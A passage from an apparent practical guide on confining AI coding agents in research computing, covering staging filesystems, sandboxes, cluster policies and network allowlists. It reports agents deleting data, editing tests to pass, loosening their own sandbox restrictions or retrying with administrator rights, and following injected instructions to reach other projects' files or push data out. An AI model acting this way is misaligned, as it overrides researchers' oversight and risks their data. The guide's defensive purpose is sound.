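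A prompt before a reversible edit achieves little. If the agent breaks a committed script, the researcher can see the change in git and restore the old version. She has to judge the edit in either case, and it is easier to do so afterward, when she can run the script. Three kinds of change are different:

- **Deleting files that have no checked copy.** Nothing remains to compare or restore.
- **Overwriting the only copy of a file.** The loss is the same, but the file still exists under its old name, so people may not notice.
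- **Changing a shared folder.** A colleague's job may read the altered file within minutes, and restoring the file does not correct that job's results.

Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the agent delete files with `rm`, as well as edit, move and copy them, inside the working folder without asking, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic recommends the mode to users who prefer to review changes later with `git diff`. If the agent deleted the lab's `results/` folder in this mode, no prompt would appear, and `git diff` would not show the loss because git ignores that folder.

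Claude Code's auto mode is stricter about deletion. By default, the reviewing model blocks irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, git commands that would discard uncommitted work, and wildcard deletions in shared scratch directories. Before a command that could discard work, Claude Code also runs `git status` and shows the reviewing model whether there are uncommitted changes. But most file edits inside the working folder skip this review, so the agent could still overwrite a results file with its editing tool.

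Reverting an edit to a script may not undo what the script did when it ran. The agent that deleted the voice samples did so by changing a script, and git could have restored the script but not the samples. Letting an agent edit code without approval is therefore safe only if the original files are read-only before anyone runs the code.

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits unsupervised destructive or high-impact file operations on its clusters. NSF NCAR offers a sample instruction file that tells agents to ask before they delete files, change permissions or run recursive commands, which act on a folder and everything under it. Such a file helps, but the harness does not enforce it. Zhong and colleagues found that the model did not follow its instructions in 56 of the 290 reports, and in 28 of these the instruction had dropped out of a long conversation. An ask rule on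 `rm` is more reliable because the harness enforces it, but the rule does not catch an agent that deletes files with a line of Python.

### Staging changes until the user commits them

Under staging, the agent works on what look like the real files, but the system keeps its changes separate until the user commits them. The user can then judge the changes themselves instead of predicting what a command will do. A git branch provides this for tracked files, and YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, provides it for every file the agent can reach.

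**Staging.** When the agent changes an existing file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and directs the agent's later reads and writes to the copy. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but keeps the original. The agent cannot commit these changes itself. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, then commits or discards the changes.

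**Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS records the current state and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to any earlier state. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned states, so the agent can undo a mistaken return and the user can see what happened. OverlayFS, a standard Linux system that also keeps changes separate from the original files, combines all changes in one layer. Separating them by command requires adding a new layer each time, and in the team's tests OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots.

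**Access rules.** Staging cannot undo a read, so YoloFS also controls access to each path. A rule can allow everything, allow only reading, ask before writes, ask before any access, or refuse access. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. In Claude Code, by contrast, a broad deny rule takes precedence over more specific rules. When a program tries to open a path under an ask rule, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path and the operation. YoloFS refuses access if the user doesn't answer, and the user can save an answer for later sessions.

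The team tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, the agent saw the list of changed files, recognized that something was wrong and undid the damage in 8, without being told to look for it. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as part of the task. One of these was a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but no human reviewers took part, so the test does not show how often users would have done so.

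A second test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. A program played the user and approved every request.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions. But Codex had just as few with an ordinary sandbox, because Codex requests approval only when a command has to run outside it. The ability to show and undo changes is therefore a stronger reason to use YoloFS than the reduction in prompts.

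Both tests used tasks far simpler than research. The projects in the first test had 10 to 41 lines of code, so two missing files were easy to notice, whereas an analysis can write thousands of files in one step. The tests also used product versions from early 2026, and Claude Code has since replaced most of its approval prompts with automated review.

YoloFS covers files but not databases or outside services. It also runs as an add-on inside the Linux kernel, so on a shared cluster only the administrators could install it. Even if they did, a cluster job would run on another machine, outside the staged view, so it would normally read the old version of a script the agent had just edited and write its output straight to the real folders.

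A lab can get much of the benefit without YoloFS by giving the agent its own clone of the code and an empty output folder. The researcher then compares the results with the originals and copies over what she wants to keep.

### Changes that raise no error

A list of changed files helps only if somebody can tell a bad change from a good one. The most harmful errors for research may be a wrong value or a changed filter in a file that the agent was supposed to edit, because nothing crashes and the result looks plausible.

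*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how well models preserve a document while they edit it. Each edit was paired with its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect editor would end up with the original. After 20 edits, three leading models of the time had lost or altered about a quarter of the content on average, across 52 fields that included crystallography and music notation. Most of the damage came from a few severe errors, with near-perfect steps in between, so someone who checks only a handful of edits could easily miss it. Weaker models mostly dropped content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to spot.

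Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later note from Microsoft Research, calls the benchmark a stress test and says that real products can reduce the damage by checking their own edits. Over 16 months, the average score for OpenAI's models also rose from about 15% to 72%, so the newest ones probably do better still. But the contrast between code and other files suggests that an agent should correct data by writing a script, not by retyping the file. The researcher can read the script and run it again on the untouched original.

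Scripts can also produce wrong results without failing. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives an example from space physics, where the task was to average an index of geomagnetic activity over three data files with no header row. The code treated the first row of data as column names and then joined the files incorrectly, which made the table 260 times too long. Python raised no error, but two simple checks caught the fault, one for growth in the number of rows and one for missing values.

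Other errors leave the table looking normal. An agent may say it excluded certain records when its query included them, or select patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) uses such cases to argue that the computation must be open to inspection, not just the final answer.

Several checks help, and each finds a different fault:

- Checksums show whether an input changed.
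- A git comparison of the analysis scripts shows changes to filters, thresholds, units and the columns used to join tables.
- Row counts and missing-value counts at each step show where records disappear or multiply.
- A test on simulated data with a known answer shows whether the script can find it.
- A fresh run from the originals in an empty folder shows whether the saved results match the current code.

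Automated checks do not catch everything. *Fail Loudly* (2026) tested two data-analysis agents on 1,054 tasks. One gave a wrong answer with no warning on 405 tasks. The other, which checked its work as it ran, gave unflagged wrong answers on 289, or about 27%. An agent may also explain away a failed check. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tested agents on scientific software, two runs went wrong because the agent saw evidence of an error but decided its setup was correct. The paper recommends treating a physically impossible value, such as zero drag on a blunt object, as evidence against the setup.

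A failed check should therefore stop the run or go to a person. The agent should not be able to edit the checks either, since some of the 290 reports describe agents that changed a test to make it pass.

### The lab's file rules

The lab's data manager takes ownership of the atlas and the existing results, so the postdoctoral researcher's account can read them but not change them. Her agent runs in a container with access to only the folders it needs. The agent gets a clone of the code and a new folder, `runs/`, for its output.

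| Files | What the agent may do | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Public expression atlas | Read | Checksums, and a new download if they fail |
| Patient sequencing reads | Nothing; its account cannot open them | The secure environment's own copy |
| Analysis code | Create and edit freely in its clone | Commits that the researcher pushes before each session |
| Existing `results/` from the atlas | Read | A copy on backed-up storage, with checksums |
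| New output in `runs/` | Create freely; ask before deleting or replacing a finished run | Running the script again |
| Unpublished protein sequences | Nothing; the container leaves them out | A copy on backed-up storage |
| Scratch | Create freely; ask before deleting by wildcard | None, so she copies out anything worth keeping |
| Colleagues' shared folders | Nothing by default; ask for each change | The owner's backup, if there is one |

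The notebook is an outside service, so file rules do not protect it. The researcher runs Claude Code in its automatic-edits mode and adds an ask rule for `rm`, because that mode would otherwise allow deletions in both writable folders. After each session, she compares the checksums, reads the changes to the analysis scripts, and runs the scripts on simulated reads in which she planted a known difference between patients and the atlas. She keeps the expected answer outside the agent's folders.

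If she asks the agent to free up disk space and it deletes too much with a script that the ask rule doesn't catch, she can lose uncommitted edits, anything she left in scratch, and the output in `runs/`. The cluster can recompute that output, and the agent can't reach the three weeks of earlier results.

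## Limiting commands and cluster jobs

A file edit changes one file, and the researcher can compare the new version with the old one. A command starts a program, which may change thousands of files, contact other machines or submit jobs that run for days. The command's text often shows little of this, so commands are the hardest actions to write rules for. On a cluster, commands can also harm people who have never used an agent.

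### Programs that run any code

Suppose the postdoctoral researcher gets tired of approving `python summarise.py` and adds the allow rule `Bash(python *)`. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. That code can delete folders, read keys, contact websites and start other programs, so the rule permits almost everything her account can do. A rule that allows R, Julia or the shell is just as broad.

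A rule that names one script, such as `Bash(python summarise.py)`, is only slightly narrower, because in automatic-edits mode the agent can rewrite the script without asking. The rule limits the agent only if the agent cannot change that script or any code the script loads.

Many other tools also run any command passed to them. Anthropic's example is `Bash(devbox run *)`, a rule for a tool that sets up software environments. The rule matches anything after `run`, including a command that deletes the project, so Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command. On a cluster, `sbatch` is probably the most powerful tool of this kind, because it runs a whole script on another machine, often while nobody is watching.

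When a user answers a command prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the rule for that git repository. A broad rule that made sense inside a container still applies when someone opens the repository outside the container, where it may be unsafe.

### Rules that match command text

Claude Code splits a line that joins several commands and checks each part against the rules. It runs the line without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. It ignores some harmless prefixes, such as `timeout 30`, when matching commands to rules. It also runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `head` and `grep`, without asking.

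This makes the rules more accurate, but they can still miss dangerous commands. A shell is a programming language that can express the same action in many ways, so nobody can list every form of a dangerous command in advance. The filter also reads the command before it runs, when some of the values that determine its effect may still be unknown. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 command denylists on GitHub were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

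Allow rules fail more safely than deny rules. An allow rule that misses a harmless command causes an unnecessary prompt in manual mode, while a deny rule that misses a harmful command may let it run. It is therefore better to list the commands that may run and have the harness prompt for approval of everything else.

### How a sandbox confines a command

A sandbox ignores the command's text and limits what the program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code, which uses a tool called bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. If the agent runs `python summarise.py` in this sandbox, the following happens:

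1. Claude Code starts Python with a list of the folders it may write to and any folders it may not read.
2. Whenever the script tries to open a file, the operating system checks the path and refuses anything outside the limits, however the code is written.
3. If the script starts another program, that program inherits the limits and passes them on to any program it starts.
4. Network connections go through a separate program outside the sandbox, which checks each host against the network allowlist.

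By default, the script can write only inside the working folder but can read most of the computer. NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing center, warns that if child processes don't inherit the limits (step 3), the boundary is "much weaker than it appears".

Since the limits hold for any command, the harness can prompt for approval less often. Claude Code has an auto-allow setting that runs sandboxed commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, which would take a session from 50 prompts to 8.

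Anthropic does not say how many people or sessions the figure covers, or how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. The baseline was a version of Claude Code that asked before most commands. Someone who already uses automated review gets fewer prompts, so the sandbox has fewer to remove. It would also remove fewer prompts for a lab that mostly runs cluster jobs, because those jobs run outside the sandbox.

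Auto-allow can also override ask rules that the user relies on. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation from May 2026, these rules apply only to commands that cannot run in the sandbox. Even with an ask rule on `rm`, the agent could therefore delete a writable `results/` folder without asking, although Claude Code would still ask before deleting the home directory. Users can make their ask rules apply in the sandbox by choosing the "regular permissions" setting, but this brings back the other prompts too.

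### What a sandbox costs

Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Docker, a common container program, does not run inside Claude Code's sandbox. Builds that download packages can also fail, and Zhong and colleagues report the same for test suites and GPU programs.

When the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. This prompt deserves more care than most, because approving it removes the operating system's limits for that command. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off this option.

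Claude Code's default is riskier when the sandbox cannot start, because it shows a warning and then runs commands without one. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes this a hard failure instead. Cluster users should check this setting. Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* says that agents' sandboxes often do not work on login nodes, so it tells users to rely mainly on approval settings.

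Containers may not solve the problem either. Purdue has set up Apptainer, the container software on its clusters, to give every container write access to the user's home, scratch and project folders. An agent inside a container can delete the user's files in those folders unless the user turns that access off.

Newer tools address some of these gaps. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that needs no administrator rights, so cluster users could in principle install it themselves. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules inside the operating system, including rules about sequences of actions, and gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action. It slowed work by 1.9% to 8.4% and prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior in 361 test tasks, so a lab using it would still need backups.

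### Charles University's two versions of Claude Science

A sandbox can also cut the agent off from the cluster's scheduler. Charles University in Prague offers Claude Science on its Chimera cluster in two versions, which Charles University's *Claude Science SANDBOX on Chimera* compares:

| | Standard version | Sandboxed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Science's sandbox | Off | On |
| Tools for submitting and checking Slurm jobs | Yes | No |
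| Tools for creating and extracting archives | Yes | No |

The cluster tools have to start programs through Chimera's software module system, which the sandbox does not permit, so users cannot use the sandbox and the tools in the same session.

The standard version can therefore do far more damage. Charles University's *Claude Science on Chimera* warns that this version can access any file the user's account can, and can submit and cancel jobs. The university recommends the sandboxed version for research that does not need the agent to operate the cluster. Switching partway through a project is awkward because the two versions keep separate sign-ins and histories, so work started in one does not appear in the other.

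Charles University also offers a middle option for agents that run on the researcher's own computer. Its *AI Interfaces for Chimera* describes specific tools that such an agent can call instead of using a command line on the cluster. The agent can submit a job from a template, read its user's logs and, if the policy permits, cancel that user's jobs. The archive tool renames its output rather than overwriting an existing file.

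These limits work only while the agent has no other way to reach the cluster. In the standard version of Claude Science, the agent has the same tools plus unsandboxed access to the account, so it can do things the tools would block. Even an agent that has only the tools may be able to submit its own script, which runs with the account's full rights. The university says the tools are "not a security sandbox".

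### What agents do on a working cluster

Agents already do much of the work on at least one large cluster. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen et al., 2026) covers Harvard's FASRC cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. The researchers combined scheduler records with samples of the processes on login nodes, and counted a process as an agent's if a known agent harness had started it, directly or through other programs.

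People running agents made up 19.5% of the users observed but accounted for 55.8% of job submissions, 29.1% of processor time and 42.7% of GPU time. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. They canceled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. Agents often canceled a job because it was a quick trial that was going wrong.

The team also counted commands that can destroy work:

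| Command | Agents: uses per user | People: uses per user |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files with `rm -f` | 100.7 (235 users) | 17.8 (306 users) |
| Ending running processes | 40.1 (140 users) | 3.0 (8 users) |
| Discarding work with `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` | 8.3 (209 users) | 4.5 (31 users) |

These numbers measure how often the commands ran, not how often they did harm. Most of the deletions may have been agents cleaning up their own temporary files. Agents also run far more commands of every kind, so the table does not show that they are more careless per command. People who use agents may also use the cluster more heavily, and the sampling missed many short-lived processes.

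Other observations are harder to explain as routine work. When agents hit a permission error or a missing package, some made files accessible to every user on the cluster, turned off security checks on downloads, retried with administrator rights or loosened their own sandbox restrictions. Some ran computations on login nodes or submitted full-scale jobs to the test queue. One server was open to the public internet without a password. The team also found 127 exposed API keys in about three weeks, in places such as command lines that other users on the machine could read.

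The study found that in 3.5% of the uses of `rm -rf $VAR/`, the variable that should have held a folder's name was empty, so the command pointed at the root of the filesystem. Someone who approved the command would have seen a sensible-looking line with no sign that the variable was empty. Current Linux versions of `rm` normally refuse to run this exact command, but similar mistakes can delete real data.

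Agents handled some problems better than people. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. A cluster center that banned agents would lose this benefit. Zheng and colleagues argue that it would also struggle to enforce the ban, because agents use the same commands as people.

### USC's three layers

The University of Southern California's computing center (USC CARC) allows agents on its two clusters but installs its own settings for them. It supplies the same three layers for Claude Code and Codex, and they take effect whenever a user starts either tool.

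The model reads a text file of rules that explains where each kind of data belongs, how login and compute nodes differ, how to check a Slurm account before submitting a job, and which folders to avoid. The file helps prevent mistakes caused by wrong guesses, but the model can ignore it.

**Fixed permission rules.** The harness enforces a list of allow, ask and deny rules. The system administrator owns the file that holds them, so users cannot loosen the rules in the supported versions of the tools. The center has also turned off bypass mode.

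Before each command or file action, the harness runs `precheck.sh`, which blocks the action, allows it or prompts the user for a decision, and logs the result. Unlike a fixed list, the script can take the circumstances into account. For example, it blocks a large parallel program on a login node and returns a message directing the agent to move the work into a Slurm job.

Together, the last two layers produce results like these:

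| Blocked | Needs the user's approval | Runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| `mpirun`, a Jupyter server or other heavy work on a login node | A plain `python script.py` on a login node | Editing files |
| A destructive command aimed at another group's project folder | `sbatch`, with the job script shown to the user | Routine git commands |
| Writing to system files under `/etc` | `git push` | Software module commands |

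USC's rule against deleting data in other groups' folders is stricter than the cluster's own permissions. Colleagues can often write to shared folders, so the operating system would allow the deletion. USC blocks it because an agent working for one group rarely has a good reason to delete another group's data.

USC tested the live check with hundreds of made-up actions before relying on it. But the check reads only the command or path, so once the user approves `python script.py`, none of these layers examines what the script does. Users can also install their own copy of an agent, and the center says a firm boundary would need network and credential controls as well.

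Purdue reached a different conclusion about the same weakness. It used to publish permission files for five agents and described them as enforced on its clusters. According to Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, the center withdrew the files after testing because users install and configure their own agents, which a system-wide file does not reliably control. Purdue now supplies only instructions for the model. Those described in Purdue RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* include the valid queue names and an order never to submit a job without a time limit.

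USC's approach seems better for preventing accidents, because most accidental damage comes from people using the tools as supplied, and a control that some users could bypass still protects the rest. However, Purdue's decision prevents a false sense of security. A researcher who believes the center is enforcing rules may be less careful with her own rules.

Other centers are moving closer to USC's approach. University of Utah CHPC's *Coding Agents* asks users to switch to the center's own installations, which the center expects to make compulsory. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* says the center has begun to deploy system-wide safeguards on its supercomputer. These safeguards do not cover an agent that runs on a laptop and sends commands to Perlmutter over an ordinary remote login, because the system cannot distinguish the agent from the user.

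### Where cluster centers disagree

Researchers have to follow their cluster's rules as well as their lab's. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* and NERSC's guidance all cover agents that run commands but differ on several points.

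| | Arizona | NERSC | Purdue | Clemson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on login nodes | No sustained or heavy work | Usually fine for light work | Light work only | Forbidden |
| Cluster jobs | A person approves each submission | The user checks the job script | Never unattended, always with a time limit | The user checks the request; no rapid loops of Slurm commands |
| Destructive commands | A person reviews each one | Keep important files outside the agent's writable folder | The agent asks first | Review job cancellations carefully; leave shared software alone |
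| Repeated steps without approval | Forbidden | Broad access only in an isolated container | Acceptable for research code, not for managing data or jobs | Limited tasks, such as summarizing logs |

Arizona, NERSC and Purdue hold users responsible for whatever an agent does under their accounts. Purdue says this applies exactly as if the user had typed the command. A researcher could therefore lose access to the cluster over an action she never saw.

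Clemson's ban on running agents on login nodes is simple to follow. It also limits the resources an agent can use, because a Slurm job has a fixed number of processors, a memory limit and an end time. Clemson's example session has four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, and ends after two hours. The drawback is that the processors stay reserved but idle while the agent waits for the model or for a person to answer a prompt. NERSC's rule avoids this waste but relies on users to notice when light work becomes heavy.

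Policies differ most on whether agents may work in loops. Arizona forbids an agent to change code, run it, evaluate the result and repeat without a person's approval of each action. Most agents normally work this way. Claude Code's auto mode appears to break the rule because a model, not a person, approves the actions. A user in Arizona who accepts the default settings may therefore be in violation from the first session. Arizona also says that safeguards written only in a prompt do not count as human oversight. Stanford University, by contrast, shows users of its Sherlock cluster how to run agents from scripts and batch jobs.

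Arizona's reasons are that agents behave unpredictably and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct what an agent did. NERSC, however, worries that people who approve too many routine actions stop paying attention. At the median rate in the Harvard study, an agent issues a command about every 17 seconds. One approval can cover several commands, but few people could review commands at that pace while doing other work.

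Purdue's more practical approach separates research from operations. Mistakes in analysis code usually do little harm and show up quickly, so the agent can try things freely. Moving data, canceling jobs and changing permissions can do lasting damage, so a person reviews each command. But analysis code can also delete files, so the distinction works only if a sandbox or container limits what the code can access.

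### After the scheduler accepts a job

A check at submission covers the account to charge, the queue, the number of processors and the time limit, but not what the program does once it starts, so a four-hour job on 16 processors can pass every check and then delete a colleague's folder.

A sandbox around the agent does not restrict its Slurm jobs either. The sandbox's limits pass from a program to the programs it starts, but Slurm starts the jobs, usually on another machine.

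The code that runs can also differ from what the researcher approved. Slurm copies the job script when the user submits it, but the Python files that the script calls aren't read until the job runs. If the job waits in the queue for six hours, the agent may have edited those files since the researcher read them.

*ASCEND* (2026) shows that jobs can easily bypass a submission check. The system has a command that compares job requests with the site's rules, but the agent also has an ordinary shell and can reach the scheduler directly. In the paper's research cases, every job went through ordinary scheduler commands rather than the check, under the supervision of the system's developers.

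*Diamond Agent* (2026) leaves less of the work to the agent. Fixed rules enforce resource and credit limits, and a separate service monitors jobs and restarts failed ones a limited number of times. This guards against one of Purdue's main worries, an agent that keeps resubmitting a broken GPU job until it uses up the group's allocation. It should also reduce the load on the scheduler, because the agent no longer has to keep checking whether a job has finished.

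File permissions and scheduler records don't show whether the user wanted a job. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that reads a failed job's log and finds planted instructions to open files from another project. If the user belongs to both projects, the file permissions allow the access, and the scheduler records an ordinary job by an authorized user. Li proposes giving the agent access only to what its current task needs. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

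Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, reviewed 23 existing systems and found none that supervises the job while it runs. Metere's company, Enclawed, has built one that does, in two parts:

- **A check at launch.** A program compares each launch command with a list of approved programs and with caps on processors, running time and total use. It refuses any launch it cannot fully interpret, so an unusual command costs a refusal rather than slipping through.
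- **A supervisor during the run.** Each process in the job runs under a small program that needs regular renewal of its permission. The supervisor pauses the process if the permission lapses and kills it if a security device in the machine reports tampering.

In one test, 16 agents followed planted instructions and attempted 24 launches. The launch check blocked all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. Supervision delayed the start of a job by about three seconds and did not slow its calculations. The result is encouraging, but the company tested its own product on a small set of attacks.

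The supervisor does not check the job's input files, its parameters or the agent's report of the results, so an approved program with a wrong threshold would still run to the end. Metere advises sites to set the inputs themselves, run important jobs under an account the agent cannot use, and recompute results from the program's own output.

For most labs, it is simpler to start the job inside the same kind of container as the agent. The job then has the same limits, and a mistake in its code can reach only the folders in the container.

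### The lab's command rules

The postdoctoral researcher starts her agent inside a Slurm job with four processors and a four-hour limit. The agent runs in the lab's Apptainer container, with the usual access to her home, scratch and project folders turned off and only the folders it needs added back. The container also leaves out her SSH keys, Slurm's commands and the connection that Slurm uses to identify her.

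| Command | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `ls`, `head`, `grep`, `git diff` | Run without asking | They change nothing |
| `python`, `Rscript` and tests | Allow, but only in the container | They can write only to the code clone, `runs/` and the agent's scratch folder |
| `rm`, and git commands that discard work | Ask | An agent usually deletes in one of these ways |
| Installing packages | Ask | The package may contain harmful code |
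| `git push` | Deny | She pushes commits herself |
| `sbatch`, `srun` and `scancel` | Unavailable in the container | Jobs would run outside its limits |

The rule for `python` is reasonable here because the container protects the atlas, the earlier results and her other files, but it would be reckless on her ordinary account. She saves the rule in the container's settings rather than in the code repository, so it does not apply to a colleague who opens the repository elsewhere. She also leaves Claude Code's auto-allow setting off, because it could cancel the ask rule on `rm`.

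The agent can test its analysis on simulated reads and on a small part of the atlas without further approval. For a full run, she takes over:

1. The agent commits the finished script.
2. She reads what has changed since the last run and copies that version to a folder the agent cannot write to.
3. She submits it with the lab's job template, which fixes the account, the queue, the number of processors and the time limit. The template starts the same container on the compute node.
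4. The job writes its results to `runs/`, where the agent can read them.

Because step 2 copies the script, the code she read is the code that runs, even if the job waits overnight. The agent cannot cancel jobs, so it cannot cancel the wrong one by confusing her dozen similar job names.

She has to submit every full run herself, perhaps two or three a day. If the project later needs hundreds of runs, the lab could ask the cluster's administrators for a separate account with a small allocation and access only to the atlas, and let the agent submit jobs from that account.

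## Controlling network access and connector calls

The lab's container limits which files the agent can read and change, but it does not limit the agent's network access. An Apptainer container normally uses the same internet connection as the machine it runs on. The agent could therefore upload anything it can read, including the unpublished code and the names of the 40 candidate genes.

Data can leave when the agent's code contacts an outside host directly or when the agent passes text to a service through a connector. A list of permitted hosts limits where the code can connect, and permissions for each connector tool control the agent's use of connectors.

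### How a deny-by-default network works

On a deny-by-default network, the agent's code can reach only the hosts on a network allowlist. Claude Science works this way, as Anthropic documents. Suppose the agent's code requests a table of gene names from Ensembl, a public genome database:

1. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so the request goes to a proxy, a program on the same computer that passes traffic on.
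2. The proxy looks up the host's name on the allowlist. It finds `rest.ensembl.org`, opens the connection and returns the table. No prompt appears.
3. If the code tries a host that is not on the list, Claude Science shows a permission card, its name for an approval prompt. The card names the host, and the researcher allows or denies it.

An organization can also manage the list for all its members. A researcher who needs a new host then has to ask an administrator to add it.

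Anthropic's *Network requirements* divided the long default list into these groups in July 2026. The last column adds examples of what the services on those hosts accept.

| Group | Examples | What code can send there |
|---|---|---|
| Package management | PyPI, conda, CRAN, npm, GitHub | Packages, code, comments |
| NCBI and NIH | PubMed, BLAST | Search terms, DNA and protein sequences |
| Genomics and biology | Ensembl, KEGG, gnomAD | Gene names, genetic variants |
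| Proteomics | UniProt, Protein Data Bank, Foldseek | Protein sequences and structures |
| Literature and citations | bioRxiv, Crossref, OpenAlex | Search terms |
| Clinical and pharma | ClinicalTrials.gov, Open Targets | Names of drugs and diseases |

Members can turn off any group except package management. Claude Science also has a blocklist that nobody can shorten. According to Anthropic, it covers common ways to move data out of an organization, such as anonymous file-upload and paste sites, chat addresses that accept messages without an account, and services that open a tunnel into the user's computer.

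### Why an allowed host can still receive data

An allowlist checks where a connection goes, not what the code sends. For example, BLAST compares a submitted sequence with public ones, and its host is on the default list. If an agent in Claude Science had a lab's 40 unpublished protein sequences, its code could send them all to BLAST without a permission card appearing. Many protein projects include a BLAST search, so this could happen without an attacker and without any sign that something was wrong.

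GitHub is a harder case because anyone can open an account there. The account name comes after the host name in a GitHub address, so an entry for `github.com` covers both the lab's repository and a stranger's. An attacker could inject an instruction to push files to their own repository and include an access token for it. The default list also covers GitHub's Gist service, which is much like a paste site but requires an account.

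Anthropic's Claude Science always blocks common cloud storage addresses that put the customer's storage area, called a bucket, after the host name, because allowing the host would open every customer's bucket. Other addresses include the bucket in the host name, so a researcher can allow one without opening every other customer's bucket. GitHub repositories don't have their own host names in this way, so a lab has to allow all of GitHub or none of it. An organization that manages the list of allowed hosts can turn GitHub off, but then the agent's code can't download from it either.

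Package hosts accept uploads as well as downloads. An organization can replace PyPI and conda with an internal mirror (a local copy of the packages). Claude Science then removes the public hosts from the list. If the mirror accepts no uploads, the agent can install software from it but cannot publish to it.

### Connections that bypass the list

The allowlist covers code in the sandbox on the researcher's computer, along with connectors that run there. Other connections take different routes, as Anthropic explains in its guide for administrators:

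| Connection | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Jobs on a cluster reached over SSH | The cluster's own network |
| Jobs on Modal, a cloud computing service | A separate setting for Modal |
| Remote connectors | The permissions for each connector |
| Outside servers that run scientific models | The allowlist, but only if the organization manages it and the server has a host name |
| The app's own literature searches and article downloads | The institution's firewall, if it has one |

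Cluster jobs matter most for the invented lab. Rosetta ML Bootcamp's *Common HPC Setup*, a training guide for protein researchers, notes that many clusters give their compute nodes no internet access. A job there cannot send data out, but it also fails if it needs to download something. An agent with a command line on the login node may then retry the step there, because that node has internet access. The Kempner Institute's compute nodes do have internet access, so an agent's jobs can reach hosts that the researcher's laptop would block.

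### Protein sequences and the ColabFold server

Some scientific software routinely sends data to a public server. Programs that predict a protein's structure often start from an alignment, which lines up matching positions in related proteins from many organisms. Positions that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded protein. Building the alignment requires searching very large databases, so ColabFold, a free prediction package, sends the user's sequences to a public server that does the search.

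Claude Science includes skills, written instructions that the agent loads for a particular method. Anthropic says the skills for AlphaFold2 and Boltz-2 use the ColabFold server unless the user supplies alignment files. The skills for Chai-1 and OpenFold3 can use it too. The sequences go straight from the researcher's computer or cluster to the server, so the university's contract with Anthropic does not cover them.

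If the postdoctoral researcher asked an agent to predict structures for the 40 sequences, the agent could disclose every candidate by following the standard method. She might get no useful warning. The server, `api.colabfold.com`, was not on the default allowlist in July 2026, so code contacting it from her own computer should trigger a permission card. But the card names a host, and someone who has just asked for a structure would probably allow it. On a cluster, the allowlist does not apply, and she would see only a request to run a prediction job.

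It is unclear what happens to the sequences afterward. Passos (2025) asked about this on the mailing list for ChimeraX, a molecular viewer that can run Boltz. A ChimeraX developer replied that Martin Steinegger's lab at Seoul National University runs the server and decides its privacy policy. Another list member understood that the server keeps all alignment results to answer repeated queries faster. In UCSF ChimeraX's *what information goes out from Boltz calculations*, a developer did not know of a privacy policy but suspected that Steinegger's lab deletes the sequences. A lab that hopes to file a patent should not rely on either guess.

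ColabFold's developers warn users about this themselves. ColabFold notes that some users may not be allowed to send their sequences to a third party, and offers a program called `colabfold_search` that builds the alignment locally. There are several ways to keep the sequences private:

- **Build the alignments locally.** ColabFold needs 940 gigabytes of disk space for its databases and about 128 gigabytes of memory for the search. This is too much for most laptops but manageable on many clusters.
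- **Use a private server.** Boltz can send its requests to another address, as nf-core's *Boltz* explains. Some institutions run a whole prediction service. GWDG's *Protein-AI FAQ*, from a German research computing center, says that it stores sequences for 30 days and does not train models on them.
- **Choose a model that needs no alignment.** ESMFold predicts a structure from the sequence alone, often less accurately. Claude Science has a skill for ESMFold2, which Anthropic does not list among the skills that use the server.

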